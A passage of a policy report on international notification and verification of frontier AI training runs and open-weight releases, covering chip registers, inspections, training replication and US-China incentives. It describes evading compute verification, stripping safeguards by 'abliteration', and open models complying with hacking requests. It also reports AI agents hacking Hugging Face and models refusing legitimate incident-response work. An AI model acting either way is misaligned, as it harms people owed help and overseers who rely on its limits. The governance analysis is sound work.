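| 3 June | Short update with the results; internal use begins | Fuller notice; 30-day standstill on release; restricted internal use |
| 17 June | No action | Replies due after 14 days; silence counts as no objection |
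| 1 July | Public release | Replies due from states that asked for another 14 days |
| 3 July | No action | Standstill ends; selected defenders get access, including some abroad |
| 1 September | No action | Public release with any added safeguards |
| 1 October | Review of the first three months of use | Review of the first month of use |

In the middle column, the developer releases the model on the day it planned, and other states have had five months' notice. A six-month reply period starting on 1 February would have ended on 1 August, only a month after the release. If it had started with the fuller notice on 3 June, it would have ended on 3 December.

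In the right-hand column, the public waits 62 days longer than the developer wanted. The standstill accounts for only two of those days, because the developer had already planned to spend most of June on internal use and launch preparations. A developer that wanted to release the model as soon as testing finished would be delayed by the full 30 days. The other 60 days are for defenders, about as long as Anthropic gave them between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. The state of origin could refuse a request for those 60 days, but only after considering it in good faith.

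Affected states would find the fourteen-day consultation period hardest. They could prepare for it between February and June, since the short notice lists the planned tests and names an official who answers questions. Kenya could find out in those months which of its hospitals run outdated software, then decide in June what to ask for.

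## Checking a notification while protecting secrets

Kenya's preparations would be wasted if the notice it received in February were false, and it could not have prepared at all if the state of origin had never mentioned the example model. A notice is false if, for instance, the state reports 10²⁵ FLOP for the model instead of 3.6 × 10²⁵, or leaves out a bad test result. Other governments can at least question a false notice.

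*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, separates the same two problems. To check a declared use of computing power, inspectors have to find out whether the developer did what it reported and whether this met the rules. To check for undeclared uses, they have to rule out both hidden work in known data centres and hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will pick the easiest route, so the chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false total 95% of the time but a secret data centre only 20% of the time, the state's risk of being caught is 20%.

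A missing notice is harder to detect than a false one because a visit to one data centre does not prove that there isn't another somewhere else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests a partial solution. The supply of computing power is finite, so the more of it inspectors can account for, the less is left for a secret project. But they would have to look at every large data centre in a country, whereas they can check a false notice at the site it names.

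A government that gives no notice may not be lying. The developer may have hidden the run from it, or it may have assessed the model honestly and found no significant risk. The International Law Commission's commentary therefore describes a request under article 11 as asking for a "second look". The requesting state needs more than a "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". If the duty to notify depended on a compute threshold, the two states would only have to establish how much compute the run used.

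### What a state may withhold

Article 14 of the Commission's articles, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), lets the state of origin withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide "as much information as possible under the circumstances".

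This wording gives a software company broad protection. The word "vital" limits the first two grounds but, on a natural reading, not the third, intellectual property, which covers nearly everything about a frontier model. The secrecy clause in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the Law of Transboundary Aquifers*, which deal with shared groundwater, mentions only national defence and security. An AI treaty would do better to start from that version and add a narrow exception for trade secrets.

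Article 14 lets a state withhold information, but it does not say the state can skip the notice. The United States could reasonably refuse to send Kenya the example model's weights. But if it concealed that tests could not rule out serious help with hacking, it would be withholding the main thing Kenya needed to know, which would be hard to defend as good faith. A secret military model is a harder case, because the government would probably argue that even the model's existence was information vital to national security.

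The article does not specify who decides what is vital. If the two states can't agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, article 19 lets either demand a fact-finding commission. Each state nominates one member, and those two choose a chair from a third country. The states must consider the commission's report in good faith but need not follow it. Pre-training the example model takes 52 days, so it could finish long before the commission has a chair.

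### What is sensitive in an AI notice

The weights are the most valuable secret, because anyone who steals them has the model. Training methods come next, including the code, the choice of data and ways to save computation, because they could help a competitor build an equally good model for less. A developer can leave both out of a notice and report the planned FLOP total without explaining how it will use that computation.

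An affected state has a real interest in the details of tests for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't need all of them. Kenya, for example, needs to know that a model can break into a hospital network, and perhaps which software it attacked, but not the prompts that made the attack work. Secrecy also protects the tests, because a developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model to pass.

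Experts disagree more about how sensitive the locations of computing sites are. Baker and colleagues consider them less sensitive than weights or algorithms, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues worry that an army that depends on AI chips will not want an adversary to know where all the chips are. They recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment so that inspectors can visit without seeing it.

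Past cases give reason to take the secrecy objection seriously. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the security apparatus that protected his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to look inside the civilian biotechnology industry and might have learned trade secrets. For AI, a short notice reveals very little, but protecting secrets becomes harder when another state wants proof that the notice is accurate.

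### Finding the chips

The table compares the main checks. Some work best together, because a register is only as good as the inspections behind it.

| Check | What it can detect | What it reveals | Whether it works today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and data centres | Large computing sites without a matching notice | Owners and locations | States could set one up within a year |
| Data centre inspection | Unregistered chips, false chip counts | Layout and equipment | Yes, if the host agrees |
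| Power data and satellite images | Large hidden sites | Location and size, but not the work inside | Yes for big sites, doubtful for small ones |
| Reports from chips or attached sensors | False totals, hidden work at known sites | Possibly code and data, unless the system protects them | Not securely enough |
| Re-running samples of training | A false account of how the developer made a model | Weights, code and data, to whoever repeats the training | In research, but unproven for frontier models |
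| Interviews and whistleblowers | Both false and missing notices | Whatever the staff disclose | Yes, but nobody knows how reliably |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates registers as highly feasible. Owners would report their chips and the chips' locations, and update the entry whenever they sold any. A separate register would cover data centres. One suggested cut-off is a power draw of one megawatt, about enough to run 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

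That cut-off is too high for a notification threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At the speed assumed for the example model, 1,000 chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second and reach 10²⁵ in 289 days. A developer willing to train for about that long could therefore cross the threshold in a data centre that never appeared on the register. The cut-off would have to be several times lower, or apply to all of a developer's sites together.

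New chips are easier to track than old ones. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make the main processing part of nearly all AI chips, though he called this speculative. Inspectors could record chips as they left the factory and later check where a random sample had gone. But one study cited by Baker and colleagues estimated that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data centre chips in 2023 alone. A government would mostly depend on owners to report chips already in use, and Scher admits that it would be hard to prove to another country that every owner had done so.

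Inspectors could compare the register with what they find in the building. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would give them ongoing physical access. To make this effective, it would also ban anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and let states demand an inspection of a suspicious site. Such close monitoring makes sense for enforcing a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, but occasional visits could be enough for a treaty that only requires notices.

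*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the nuclear agency's methods one by one as a possible guide for AI. Some would transfer fairly directly, such as checking a building's design for hidden rooms during construction and leaving behind cameras that show whether they have been tampered with. But even a perfect count of chips doesn't show what they are computing.

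Power use gives some idea of where to look. An H100 draws about as much electricity as an average home, according to Scher, so the example model's 20,000 chips would use as much as a small town. Satellites can often spot a site of that size from its buildings or its heat. But a determined government could hide the site underground or under water, or divide the training among many small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that dividing a run reduces efficiency only slightly. If so, satellite images would be much less useful.

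The main advantage of satellite images is that they don't require the other state's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups methods by the access they need, with a separate category for those that need little or none. Kenya could buy images of a suspected site and attach them to a request under article 11. The images would support the request better than a rumour would, though they would not prove that anyone was training a model.

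### Finding out what the chips did

Some AI chips already have security features that could be used to record what the chips compute. Such a chip would start only with approved software and would sign a record of the code and data used to produce each model. This would give inspectors more detail than any other method, and encryption could keep the details from everyone else.

But the chip would belong to the party under inspection, and a state could spend years trying to break it. People with far fewer resources have broken similar devices. Baker and colleagues recall that a graduate student with a laptop defeated one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD security technologies of this kind. Owners can't repair most hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would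 cost $120 billion.

Separate devices might avoid some of these problems. Network taps would record samples of the data that chips send one another, and sensors would measure power or temperature. Both governments could agree on the design and take some of the devices apart to look for hidden functions. Harack and colleagues think states might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the best taps would require changes to the hardware around the chips, and an accurate system might need a device for every chip, or millions in total. One sensor for each rack of servers would be much cheaper but less precise.

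Inspectors could also repeat part of the training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains how this could work. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals, together with the data, the code and settings such as the random seed. An inspector picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training from the earlier one and checks whether the result matches the later one. The inspector checks only a sample of the run because repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original.

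Suppose the developer of the example model divides its records into 1,000 segments and fakes 50 of them. If inspectors repeat 60 segments chosen at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one fake. Repeating them would take 6% of the original computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes methods that add as little as 1.3%. For the example model, that is 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or about two weeks on 1,000 chips.

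These figures assume that a fake segment would fail the check, but one might pass. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers had found ways to forge records of this type using little compute, and that nobody had shown how to make the method practical for the largest models. The 2023 methods addressed every attack published up to then, but a government with its own researchers could look for new ones. Re-running also can't confirm a plan in advance. It could show in April that the developer had kept to its February notice, but by then pre-training would be nearly over. And it can't detect a second model whose records the developer never handed over.

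### Asking the people who did the work

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret run, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. For a team of 20, it is about 18%. The 1% is invented. A government would choose loyal people for a secret project, so the 18% estimate may be too high.

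Whistleblowers need someone outside the company to report to. An office in their government will do if the company is hiding a run from that government, but if the government is sending false notices, they need to reach someone it does not control. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, which would make it harder for a state to silence them. They also suggest anonymous reports, financial rewards, and letting employees see some of what their employer has declared. A public register would make this last step easy, since any engineer who had worked on a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could see that the notice listed it as 10²⁵.

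Inspectors could prevent the channel from being used for general leaks by limiting it to a few agreed questions, such as whether the total is right, whether the developer left out any tests and whether it is training another large model. They could ask the same questions in interviews, where people who are covering something up may contradict one another. People could answer all of these questions without describing the training method.

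Harack and colleagues think information from staff is too unreliable for a treaty to depend on it alone, though they accept that states could start collecting it quickly. Baker and colleagues give it a larger role because it can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks. For instance, tampering with the chips requires people, who could report it. Both views may soon need revising, since the number of possible whistleblowers falls as AI takes over more of the work.

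Whether or not a treaty mentions intelligence agencies, they will look for secret training runs. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Kenya has little ability to spy on Californian data centres, so it would depend on a stronger state to do so and share its findings.

### Checking the total for the example model

Inspectors who know the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran can check the declared total without seeing the model. Suppose each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and the developer reports a utilisation of 40%, meaning that the chips achieve 40% of their top speed on average:

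20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × (52 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The notice passes, but a declared total of 10²⁵ would fail unless the developer could explain why its chips had run at only 11% of their top speed.

The number of chips and their top speed are fairly easy to establish, and power records show when the work began and ended. Utilisation is harder to establish because it depends on the developer's software. If inspectors can estimate it only to within a tenth of its value, they can't distinguish 40% from 44%. The difference, 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could have gone into another model. An error of that size would not matter much under a notification threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it is more than three times the limit at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would ban a run.

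The same percentage matters far more at a larger site or over a longer period. The 10% error in this table is an assumption.

| Chips under inspection | Period | Total at 40% utilisation | Hidden run within a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 52 days | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 20,000 | 145 days | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| 200,000 | 52 days | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

In the last row, the developer could train the whole example model in secret and stay within the inspectors' margin of error. The cluster in that row is a realistic size, since Baker and colleagues put frontier development close to hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. To notice a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations among 200,000 chips over 52 days, inspectors would need an error below about 3%.

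Inspectors could also check whether the declared work ran slower than it should, since a hidden run would take computing time away from it. They could find the expected speed by repeating a sample of the declared work on the same type of chip. The developer could reply that its software was inefficient, and this might be true.

### Sharing conclusions instead of secrets

A treaty could sort the information into tiers.

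| Tier | Information about the example model | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Developer, planned FLOP, dates and tests; later, a summary of the findings | Everyone |
| Restricted | Exact sites, number of chips, test results, safety case | An agency, and states that accept the secrecy rules |
| On the premises | Weights, code, training data, prompts that produced dangerous answers | Inspectors, who take away only their conclusions |

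Inspectors could examine the third tier on the developer's premises without taking copies. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives stay with inspectors throughout a visit, and an AI company could insist on the same. It could also search the inspectors for storage devices as they leave. This is probably the easiest arrangement to start with, because developers already let some outside evaluators work with unreleased models. It would not satisfy a state that suspected the company of showing inspectors a model other than the one it had notified.

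Harack and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, a neutral data centre that the states build and guard together. The developer would send in its encrypted model and records, the inspecting state would send in its tests, and only the results would come out. Neither side could copy the other's material. A result of just "pass" or "fail" could carry almost no stolen information. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a limited version of this, using chips with security features to run confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology.

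The developer could prevent a substitution by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string doesn't reveal the file, but it will no longer match if anyone changes it. A commitment to the weights would let inspectors confirm later that the tested model is the one customers are using. The same technique could limit abuse of article 14. The state of origin would publish a commitment to whatever it had withheld from the notice, and if a dispute arose, the fact-finding commission could read the original and confirm that nobody had changed it.

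A body that reports only its conclusions needs other states' trust. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic, for example, had to rely on METR's judgement because of Anthropic's redactions. Kenya would have to rely on an international body's judgement in the same way. Scholefield and colleagues propose that the AI safety institutes audit a company's information security and management as well as its models. According to Baker and colleagues, a third party is less likely than a rival government to be suspected of theft, but it may take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence service. They mention a possible compromise in which a national inspection office employs citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

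CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board on independently confirming how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. The brief treats protecting confidential information as part of that task.

### How close the technology is

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They assume pessimistic conditions, including rapid improvements in training methods and states determined to protect military secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* expresses similar confidence that verification is possible and asks governments to support work on the tools.

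Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until researchers solve a long list of problems, most of which had received little or no work by early 2025. They count $4.1 million in 2024 grants for one promising family of devices, enough to buy about 140 H100s. Scher, who wants a much stricter treaty than notification would require, told his audience that methods for monitoring chip use were at an early stage and that researchers were "not totally sure what to do".

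These experts disagree less than it seems. They all think states can find the largest data centres, and none thinks anyone can yet reliably prove to a hostile government what the chips inside are doing. They differ mainly over how long it will take to make such proof possible, and whether governments will pay for it.

Governments may refuse to sign a treaty they can't verify, but how much verification they demand depends partly on how much harm they expect from secret violations. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved its verification problem, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A ban on large training runs is more like the chemical treaty, since a state that cheated could gain a decisive lead while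 the others complied. A duty to notify stops nobody from training, so a state that conceals a model gains much less over those that report theirs. It is harder to say how much detection rivals would demand, but for most states a register, occasional inspections and a safe way for staff to report violations would be much better than relying on the developer's word.

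## Notifying before model weights are published

In June 2026, a US order could take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after their release because Anthropic controlled the servers that held their weights. The order covered only foreign users, but Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. If Anthropic had published the weights on launch day, the same order would not have stopped other people from running the copies they had downloaded.

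Suppose the developer of the example model now plans to publish its weights. A government that hears about this only after the upload can still warn its hospitals and banks, but it has almost nothing left to negotiate because the developer can no longer add filters, limit access or postpone the release.

### What changes once anyone can download the model

People copy popular open-weight models quickly and build on them. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026. Once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went. The state of origin can punish the developer, but it can't switch off a copy in another country.

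Publishing the weights also lets people get around the safeguards. An online service usually has filters on its servers, but a person who runs the weights at home doesn't have to use them. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone can undo that with some fine-tuning or with "abliteration", a way of editing the weights to suppress refusals. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that this takes little skill or money, and that Hugging Face already has thousands of model versions without safeguards.

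Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026).

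An assessment before publication therefore has to assume that the safeguards are gone. The safety case for the online version of the example model relied partly on filters that blocked 98% of harmful requests. For the published weights, only the tests of the model's abilities still count, and they have to meet a higher standard. An online service can close a criminal's account after a few suspicious attempts, but a criminal who has the weights can keep trying unobserved. If the model succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

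### Domestic rules and no international one

The official American and Chinese schemes of 2025 and 2026 are domestic, and none requires one state to notify another before a company publishes weights. The EU's AI Act covers some open-weight models, with exemptions, but it is a market access rule. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reviewed the EU, the United States, China, the UK and international forums, and found no commonly adopted standards.

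China has come closest to requiring notice before publication. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers abroad that day, before the rules were final, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes these licences as automatic. The draft would not cover technology that is already public, which makes sense because licensing cannot undo publication.

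A few exports would be illegal. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and the core technology of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

Within about a week, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed their registration. MiniMax's registration covers open release and overseas licensing for some recent and forthcoming models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Chinese officials are therefore notified of at least some models before the public can download them, but this prior notification happens only within China.

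Chinese scholars have proposed stricter systems. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a plan that the law professor Chen Bing presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. For basic technology, developers would only have to file details with regulators. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would in principle not publish technology that is central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of forbidden releases that would include any model whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or find security holes.

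The United States has a voluntary review of up to 30 days for models that are very good at hacking, but the framework that officials completed in August exempts American companies' open models (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Wall Street Journal). The exemption therefore covers models that developers can't fix after release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that they pose foreseeable risks and should be included in the review.

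An earlier American rule had the same gap. In January 2025 the government announced a worldwide licensing requirement for exporting the weights of advanced closed models, but the requirement did not cover published weights. The government withdrew the rule two days before the requirement was due to take effect.

| Scheme | Duty before publication | Recipient and period | Main exemptions | Status |
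|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft export controls | Registration; simplified licence for open-source exports | Chinese authorities; no standstill reported | Online access; technology already public | Proposed October 2026; some registration already required |
| Chen Bing's plan | Filing, security assessment or no publication, depending on the technology | Chinese regulators; no period reported | None reported | Academic proposal |
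| US testing framework | None for American open models | US government; up to 30 days for closed models | American open-weight models | Voluntary, since August 2026 |
| US export rule of January 2025 | None for published weights | Commerce Department, for closed weights | Published weights | Withdrawn |

The Paris Declaration does not require notice either. In the version from the Government of the Netherlands, developers acknowledge the risk from "the removal or circumvention of safeguards, including abliteration". They want to address it while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety purposes". The signatories did not agree on what a developer should do when it can't do both.

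### Why Chinese developers publish

An international rule would mostly concern Chinese companies, since they make most of the capable open-weight models, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* notes (Hedlin, 2026). Cheung and Wang explain why these companies publish their weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, developers worldwide help improve the model, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to it. Li Zixuan of Z.ai says his company also needs to be open to win American customers, because "people just don't accept your API", meaning paid access through its servers.

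The Chinese government has its own reasons to support open-weight models. Its ministries, banks and armed forces can run them offline on classified data without depending on a foreign supplier. It also presents open models as help for developing countries, and 29 countries signed up in July as founding members of a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. But Chinese companies don't always publish their models. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max without publishing the weights.

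Official support has limits too. In July, the commerce ministry discussed curbs on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, including the option of barring public release, according to CNAS. In August, Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had been predicting an end to open releases since January 2025, but the releases had continued. The October draft seems designed to let them continue while giving Beijing a way to stop them. A Straits Times columnist interprets it the same way in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026).

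### The warning that closed models give

Closed models are more capable than open-weight ones, so a dangerous ability will probably appear in a closed model first. Other states then have some time before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Researchers estimate this time from how long ago a closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight model.

The overall gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb puts the gap at 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 and finds that it has varied from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

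The gap may be somewhat wider for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Estimates of the gap also depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, so those results may understate the gap.

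A notice about a closed model lengthens the warning if it arrives before release. Take the closed version of the example model, with a fuller notice about hacking on 3 June 2027 and a planned release on 1 July. The table counts the lag from 1 July even if the developer then waits until September, because postponing a closed model doesn't slow down most people who are training an open one. (It might slow a developer that relies on distilling the closed model's output.)

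| Estimate of the lag | Open-weight equivalent appears | Warning after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 months, the smallest overall gap (yaroslavvb) | Early September 2027 | About 95 days |
| 3.4 months overall, for GLM-5.2 (yaroslavvb) | Mid-October 2027 | About 130 days |
| 4 months overall, the 2026 average (Epoch AI) | 1 November 2027 | 151 days |
| 4 to 7 months for hacking (AISI) | Between 1 November 2027 and 1 February 2028 | 151 to 243 days |

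For hacking, then, defenders would have about five to eight months. That is enough for one or two rounds of the usual 90-day period between finding a flaw and publishing it, but far too little to fix everything. At about 40 fixes a month, the rate VulnCheck's count implies for Project Glasswing, defenders would fix 200 to 320 flaws before the open-weight model arrived. Even if the true rate is several times higher, they would have to start with the most important systems. A hospital could use the time to install existing updates, disconnect its oldest machines and check that its backups work.

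A security fix can help attackers once it is public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported in October that GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers could use the warning period to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

Governments have fewer quick ways to reduce biological risks. In four months, they could tighten checks on orders of synthetic DNA, but they probably couldn't develop and stockpile a vaccine.

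All of this depends on someone noticing the ability in the closed model and telling other states. If the developer keeps the model for internal use and its government says nothing, other states may never be warned. An open-weight model could also be the first to have some narrower ability, since the lag is an average over many tasks. And Kenya can't tell from the lag which company will publish which model, or when, but a notice before publication would provide that information.

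### The case against a duty to notify

Part of the burden would fall on people who pose little danger. If each of the 100,000 Qwen derivatives had needed its own notice, an official who read ten every working day would have needed about 45 years. According to an open letter hosted on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026), open weights widen access to AI, encourage competition and give people more control over the technology they rely on. Paperwork would burden small developers most, since large companies already employ lawyers and testers.

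A treaty could exempt most retrained versions of a published model from notification, including abliterated ones, because the notice for the original should already have assumed that people would remove its safeguards. The exemption would need a limit on the amount of extra training, or a developer could publish a weak model and add the dangerous ability later.

Another worry is that notice will turn into licensing. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day shutdown in June helped Chinese open-weight developers and showed that the US government had found a "kill switch". China's example supports this worry, because a ministry that automatically licenses open releases could stop doing so. In the United States, it is unclear whether constitutional free speech protections cover model weights, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) argues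 that any licensing system should include such protections anyway. A notification rule would be less likely to turn into licensing if it let the developer publish on a fixed date unless the government gave written reasons that a court could review.

Open weights are also useful for defence. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate. They refused much of the work because requests to analyse an attack resembled requests to launch one. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* recounts that Hugging Face then used a compressed version of GLM-5.2. The investigators needed a model that would comply, and GLM-5.2 had refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks. For a country like Kenya, an open-weight model is also useful because no foreign government can switch it off and local researchers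 can test it without asking permission. A short delay before publication preserves these benefits, unlike a ban.

The hardest objection to notice is that one more open-weight model may add very little risk. If criminals can already download GLM-5.3, a second model of the same ability hardly helps them. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing changes little because most people lack the computing power to use the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security. That may be true of a threat to a whole country, but it is much less convincing for an attack on one hospital, given that Epoch AI's Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each.

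But this argument only works for models that are no better than what is already available. Of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracks, 23 beat every earlier one when they came out. If developers had to give notice only for such models, about 93% of releases would be exempt. The comparison should use tests of dangerous abilities instead of overall scores, and the baseline should be the last model that went through the procedure. Otherwise, ten developers could each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last without having to notify anyone.

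### A waiting period for the example model

Some developers already release a model online before publishing its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to Cheung and Wang. During those eleven days, outsiders could try the model and Moonshot could still have cancelled the upload.

A treaty could lengthen this gap to give other states and users time to find problems before the weights are published. Suppose the developer of the example model wants to publish the weights, and the model is better at hacking than any open-weight model so far. The dates are again invented. By 3 June 2027, the developer finishes testing a version with the safeguards removed, and the state of origin puts the planned publication date on the public register. The testing institutes receive the detailed results. If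 the tests support a safe online release, the developer releases the model online with filters on 1 July and publishes the weights no earlier than 1 October. Other states can send comments and their own test results during the summer. If users discover in August that the model can do something the tests missed, the developer can still withhold the weights.

Three months' notice would allow time for one normal round of software fixes. But the developer would lose most of its advantage if a competitor published a similar model first, so the wait would be hard to defend for a model that is only slightly better than its predecessors. Two weeks' notice might be enough for such a model.

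The International Law Commission's articles would still let the state of origin approve the upload over other states' objections. An affected state can ask for a better chimney filter after a power station is running, but it can't ask for a comparable fix after weights are published. Drafters therefore have good reason to require the state of origin to answer each serious objection in writing before the upload.

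## Getting rival states to notify each other

A wait before publishing weights would mostly affect Chinese companies, while a standstill on closed models would mostly affect American ones. The two measures would therefore have little effect unless the United States and China notified each other. The two governments have agreed on a channel for incident alerts, but neither has promised to tell the other about a model before a company trains or releases it.

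### Why a rival stays silent

Suppose a Chinese company plans the example model and Beijing sends Washington the short notice. American officials could work out from the planned computation and dates that the company has about 20,000 good chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to such chips, including those rented in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). After reading the notice, officials might look for the chips and try to cut off the supply.

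A notice also helps spies, who would learn which company to watch and in which weeks. They might try to steal the weights or sabotage the run by tampering with the training data. Mistrust is already high. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. China called the accusation groundless. An American official who believes the accusation will not want to tell Beijing that a better model is coming.

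Politicians in the other country may also use a notice to justify racing. Lim and Kok quote an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that called for a slowdown on safety grounds but warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". If Beijing reported a training run twice as large as any American one, opponents of a slowdown would cite the notice.

But silence can also speed up an arms race. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own forces. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had very few. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting, because an honest account would have revealed how weak he was. A country that is behind in AI may have the same reason not to disclose its progress.

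### A repeated game

A small game shows how these costs interact with the chance of getting caught. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

In a simple model, two rival states exchange notices once a round. Each round, a state gains *b* from reading the other's notice and loses *c* by sending its own, where *b* is larger than *c*. It values the next round at δ times the present one (δ is between 0 and 1). A state that stays silent still reads its rival's notice that round, but the rival detects the silence with probability *p*. If it does, the exchange ends for good, and neither state gains or loses anything more.

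If both always notify, each receives *b* − *c* in every round, which is worth *V* in total:

*V* = (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ)

Silence saves *c* now. It also brings a chance *p* of losing all the later rounds, which are worth δ*V* today. Notifying pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving, so *p*δ*V* ≥ *c*, or:

*p* ≥ *c*(1 − δ)/(δ(*b* − *c*))

With *b* = 4, δ = 0.9 and *c* = 1, the exchange is worth 30, and a detection chance of about 4% is enough to keep both sides honest. If *c* rises to 3, the exchange is worth only 10, and the detection chance must be 33%. The table shows the detection chance needed for other values, with *b* still at 4.

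| Value of the next round (δ) | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 11% | 33% |
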